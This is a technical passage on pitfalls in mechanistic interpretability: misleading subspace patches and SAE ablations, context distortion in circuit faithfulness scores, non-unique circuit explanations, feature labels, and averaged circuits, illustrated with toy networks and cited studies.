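An intervention can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units and its output are

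$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x .$$

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and an experimenter wants the network to behave as if it were 5. The hidden vectors for these inputs are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. The experimenter copies only the part of their difference along the direction $(1,1,0)$, which adds $(2,2,0)$ to the first vector and gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as intended. The direction therefore seems to carry the input, yet it doesn't involve the third unit. The intervention takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and transfers it to the second, which is otherwise inactive.

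Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on a task of choosing between two names. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP so that patching along it would reverse the information about which name came first. The patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the entire MLP increased it by 8 per cent. They then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, which corresponds to the first unit in the toy network. If the model normally used this direction to carry that information, the removal should have made little difference, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. For a direction in the residual stream, the corresponding test left most of the effect (127.5 of 140.7 per cent).

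Ablating SAE features can mislead in the same way. Suppose an SAE describes the toy network with two features, A along $(1,1,0)$ and B along $(0,-1,1)$. For an input of 1, both features activate at 1, and their sum is exactly $(1,0,1)$. Ablating A leaves $(0,-1,1)$ and changes the output from 1 to −1. This drop is twice the original output, and it occurs because the ablation sets the second unit to −1, a value it never takes.

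An SAE is unlikely to learn these two features, because a single feature along $(1,0,1)$ would reconstruct the vector just as well with less activity. SAE training also doesn't reward effects on the output, whereas the training of the direction in GPT-2 did. But building a circuit from the features with the largest attribution scores selects for large effects, so features like A would be among the first included.

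Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check. They prove that if one splits the difference between two internal states into perpendicular parts and patches each part separately, the effects sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of replacing the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. By this rule, the rest of GPT-2's MLP must have had an effect of about −55 per cent. The rule also holds for SAE features that are not perpendicular, if one includes the error term, because the features' contributions and the error sum to the vector by construction. In the toy network, A contributes 2 and B contributes −1.

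Tanyel and Ayvaz also show how much the excess depends on training. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B read film reviews and chose between "great" and "terrible". The researchers trained a direction in the last state before the output, using a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects. Patching this direction moved the log odds three times as far as replacing the whole state, and the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. Across their wider experiments, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess.

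For an SAE circuit, the equivalent check is to replace a layer's vectors with those from a contrasting review, first completely and then only along the circuit's features. If replacing the features alone moves the margin further than the full replacement does, something outside the circuit opposes them. This larger effect can be genuine. When a review contains real evidence for both labels, the praise features should have a larger effect than the whole state. The experimenter has to find the opposing features and see whether they represent a complaint or merely cancel a side effect, as B does.

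What counts as an unused route is also disputed. Makelov and colleagues point out that the distinction between used and unused routes is artificial in their toy network, because rotating the coordinates can make the misleading direction the normal carrier. They consider real models different because a rotation there would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

### States that the classifier never meets

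The first premise can also mislead when the feature lies on a route that later layers do read. Suppose that two features, $a$ and $b$, have equal activations on every real text, and that the margin is

$$m = 3 - 4\max(0,\; b - a) .$$

The second term is zero on every text, so no variation in $a$ has ever changed a decision. But if both activations are 1, ablating $a$ lowers the margin from 3 to −1. Keeping the SAE's error term doesn't prevent this. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that keeping it isolates the effect of the edit but doesn't ensure that the edited vector resembles anything the model normally processes.

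The classifier does depend on $a$ in the sense that it fails without it, but this shows how the classifier handles damage, and the explanation was supposed to show why this review got its label. To separate the two, the experimenter can replace the values of $a$ and $b$ together with those from another real text, so that they stay equal. The margin would then stay at 3. A precaution that takes less work is to compare edited vectors with ordinary ones. Makelov and colleagues did this for their patch and found that, after the patch, the MLP's output separated the two name orders strongly and in the opposite direction from normal.

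Scores for whole circuits have the same weakness, because measuring faithfulness means ablating everything outside the circuit, which gives the circuit's components inputs they would never normally get. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion and ask whether it makes standard objectives rank the worse of two circuits above the better one. They used four tasks for which researchers had already identified circuits in small language models, and ten InterpBench models with built-in circuits. The circuits consist of attention heads, MLPs and their connections, not SAE features.

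They ran four discovery methods and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. The faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. The independent measure is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on new prompts when activations from other prompts replace everything outside the circuit. For one task, completing a later year, it counts correct answers instead. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the independent measure, for the four language-model tasks.

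| Discovery method | Score with resampling | Score with means | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (simple gradients) | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG (integrated gradients) | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC (edge-by-edge patching) | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP (learned selection) | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

For the errors in the first column, the circuit ranked higher was worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. Some disagreement is also inevitable because the score is based on probabilities and the yardstick on answers. The errors can be much larger with zero ablation. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues compared the built-in circuit with altered copies of equal size. Zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, and that circuit was worse by an average of 61 points. An objective can therefore rank a known mechanism below an alternative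 even when both are among the candidates. Using a different score doesn't solve the problem either. On the four language-model tasks, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in about 8 per cent of comparisons.

To test whether context distortion was responsible, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that also corrected the ranking on new prompts. This is fairly good evidence that context matters, but they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and the same search might reverse some correct rankings. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute.

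Geng and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being its mechanism. Their study therefore shows that standard objectives can fail to identify the circuit that better reproduces the model's behaviour, but not how often that circuit is the model's actual mechanism. For an SAE circuit, a sensible response is to rank the candidates under several baselines and distrust any preference that depends on a single baseline.

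### Controls that the wrong circuit can pass

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes a case in which the first two premises are true but the circuit reveals little about the task. The study built circuits for six tasks in five language models. With attention heads and MLPs as units, ablating a task's circuit usually did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and types. But with circuits from integrated gradients, ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The random controls did not show this because they were drawn from outside the circuit, which excluded the MLPs that nearly every task needs.

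SAE features did better in a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed 28.3 per cent more of the original accuracy than ablating other tasks' circuits did. The paper also suggests that reuse may be a real property of the model rather than a defect in the circuit. Reused components resemble the general features of the news classifier, which belong to the mechanism but don't explain the choice between labels. Anyone with circuits for several labels can easily check for them, for example by ablating the business circuit on sports articles and checking whether the sports margin remains.

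### Several circuits that pass the same tests

The third premise relies on tests that different circuits can pass. The restoration test distinguishes a series circuit from one in which two features act separately, but it doesn't show how the second feature's activation depends on the first's. Suppose the praise feature's activation is $u = 2$ and the margin equals the verdict feature's activation $d$. In one circuit $d = 2u$, and in another $d = u^2$. Both give $d = 4$ on the original review and $d = 0$ after ablation. All three margin drops are 4 in both circuits, and the restoration drop is 0. The circuits give different margins only if someone sets $u$ to another value, such as 1.

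More tests can rule out some alternative circuits but never all of them, because another circuit could match every measurement so far and differ at an untested value. Guo and colleagues make the same kind of argument about recorded activations. This kind of ambiguity is manageable because anyone with the weights can always measure another point.

A deeper ambiguity remains even when one can inspect the whole network. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions permit only one set of parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to an explanation if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. The paper tests this on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A".

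Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to enumerate every subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in each of these could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also tried the reverse approach, fixing two algorithms in advance and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

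The median number of explanations found by starting from subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in models that learn many tasks.

These results come from exhaustive searches of particular networks rather than a theorem about all networks. The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a subnetwork with one unnecessary neuron counts as a separate circuit, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. But Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

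Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but there are signs of the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits found by integrated gradients and RelP for the same task. The two circuits shared only 23 per cent of their combined nodes when the nodes were attention heads and MLPs, and 16 per cent when they were neurons. Integrated gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent at the level of heads and MLPs, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

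SAEs add another source of ambiguity because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Some differences are harmless, such as doubling a feature's direction and halving its activation. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that correlated or hierarchical concepts can also support substantially different dictionaries, and in practice the learned features vary with the SAE's random seed.

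Whether uniqueness matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues replied similarly to the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, arguing that an explanation can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model. That seems right for someone who only wants to control the classifier. But the argument's conclusion is that the classifier used *this* route, and a rival circuit that passes the same tests undermines that claim.

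Researchers should therefore search for a rival circuit. They can run a second discovery method, or rerun the first without some of the features it originally selected, and keep any circuit that scores as well as the original. They can then look for an intervention for which the two circuits predict different margins, and run it. If they find no such intervention, the defensible explanation is what the two circuits have in common.

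### Labels that fit the examples but not the role

Even if the first three premises held for a unique circuit, the fourth could fail. Suppose the 20 texts that most strongly activate a feature all praise a performance, so someone labels it "strong praise". In the film review, its activation is 4 on "superb" and 1 on "acting", but ablating it on "superb" lowers the margin by only 0.1, while ablating it on "acting" lowers it by 1.5. The weaker activation may mark the thing under review, information that later layers need in order to use the evaluation. The label describes when the feature is most active but is wrong about what the feature does in this decision. Ablating the feature at all positions at once would not reveal the mistake.

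Describing more accurately when a feature activates can't solve this problem, because the error is about the feature's effect. An experimenter can instead use the label to predict margin drops before measuring them. If a feature is labeled as praise, ablating it should lower the margin in "I could have watched her for hours", which has no obvious word of praise, and lower it much less in "The poster promised superb acting, and the poster lied". If the drops instead depend on the word "superb" or the presence of an actor, the label needs to change.

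The right tests depend on what the label claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature for a particular word need not stay active when a synonym replaces that word, whereas a grammatical feature should still track its grammatical contrast when the words change. They also describe tests of whether one description fits several unrelated features, which would make it too vague to explain any of them. Comparisons with randomised models are also important because, in several settings the survey reviews, such models got interpretability scores similar to those of trained ones. A good score therefore doesn't always show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

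An imperfect feature label can be good enough for some purposes. Someone checking for gender bias may only need to know that a feature responds to gendered words. But the labels in an explanation of a single decision have to describe what the features did on that text.

### An average that describes no single decision

Researchers often average ablation effects over many texts, then draw a conclusion about how the classifier decided a single text. Suppose a classifier relies on praise for the acting in half of a set of positive reviews and on a recommendation to the reader in the other half. Ablating either feature lowers the margin by 4 on its own half and by 0 on the other, so each has an average drop of 2. The averaged circuit contains both features with equal weight, although the classifier did not use both on any one review.

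*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how much the circuits for individual prompts overlap. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest attribution scores as its circuit, then calculated what share of those nodes appeared in at least half of the task's circuits. With integrated gradients, the median share was 88.6 per cent for attention heads and MLPs but only 3.9 per cent for neurons. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B were only slightly more consistent than neurons. Ablating the few recurring neurons still damaged most tasks, so an averaged circuit can pass its ablation test while omitting nearly all of any individual prompt's circuit.

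The low reuse figure doesn't mean that the model solves every prompt differently. Ten per cent of the neurons is at least 22,900 per prompt, and many of those near the cutoff probably have tiny effects and are included by chance. But smaller circuits also had low reuse, so the cutoff alone doesn't explain the result.

An intermediate average can also come from an explanation that is right for some texts and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a method for telling these texts apart. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". They first hypothesized that the activations at a certain layer and token contained the final answer. To test this, they transferred a learned part of those activations from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as predicted. It did in about 78 per cent of cases.

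Li and colleagues then linked two inputs if transfers in both directions gave the predicted answer, and searched for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs were linked. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the final answer is C, so activations that represent only C seem to represent the answer. If A, B and C are independent and equally likely to be true or false, activations that carry only C would pass about 81 per cent of the transfer tests. This is close to the observed 78 per cent, so that result did not show that the explanation was roughly correct. They added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and eventually recovered the whole formula.

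With a text classifier, one could record the margin drops and restoration results for each review and group reviews with similar results. However, almost any explanation can look good if one keeps only the texts on which it works. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a second classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. A group of reviews should pass the same test, and it should have a description that doesn't mention the ablation results, such as "reviews that concede a fault before giving praise".

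Explaining the classifier's decision on a particular review requires running the ablations on that review, even if it belongs to a well-understood group. Repeating them on close variants, such as ones with a different actor or a different complaint, also helps. If the same features and dependencies appear in the variants that keep the praise, and the praise feature's effect disappears in those that remove it, the explanation no longer depends on a single set of measurements or on an average over unrelated texts.
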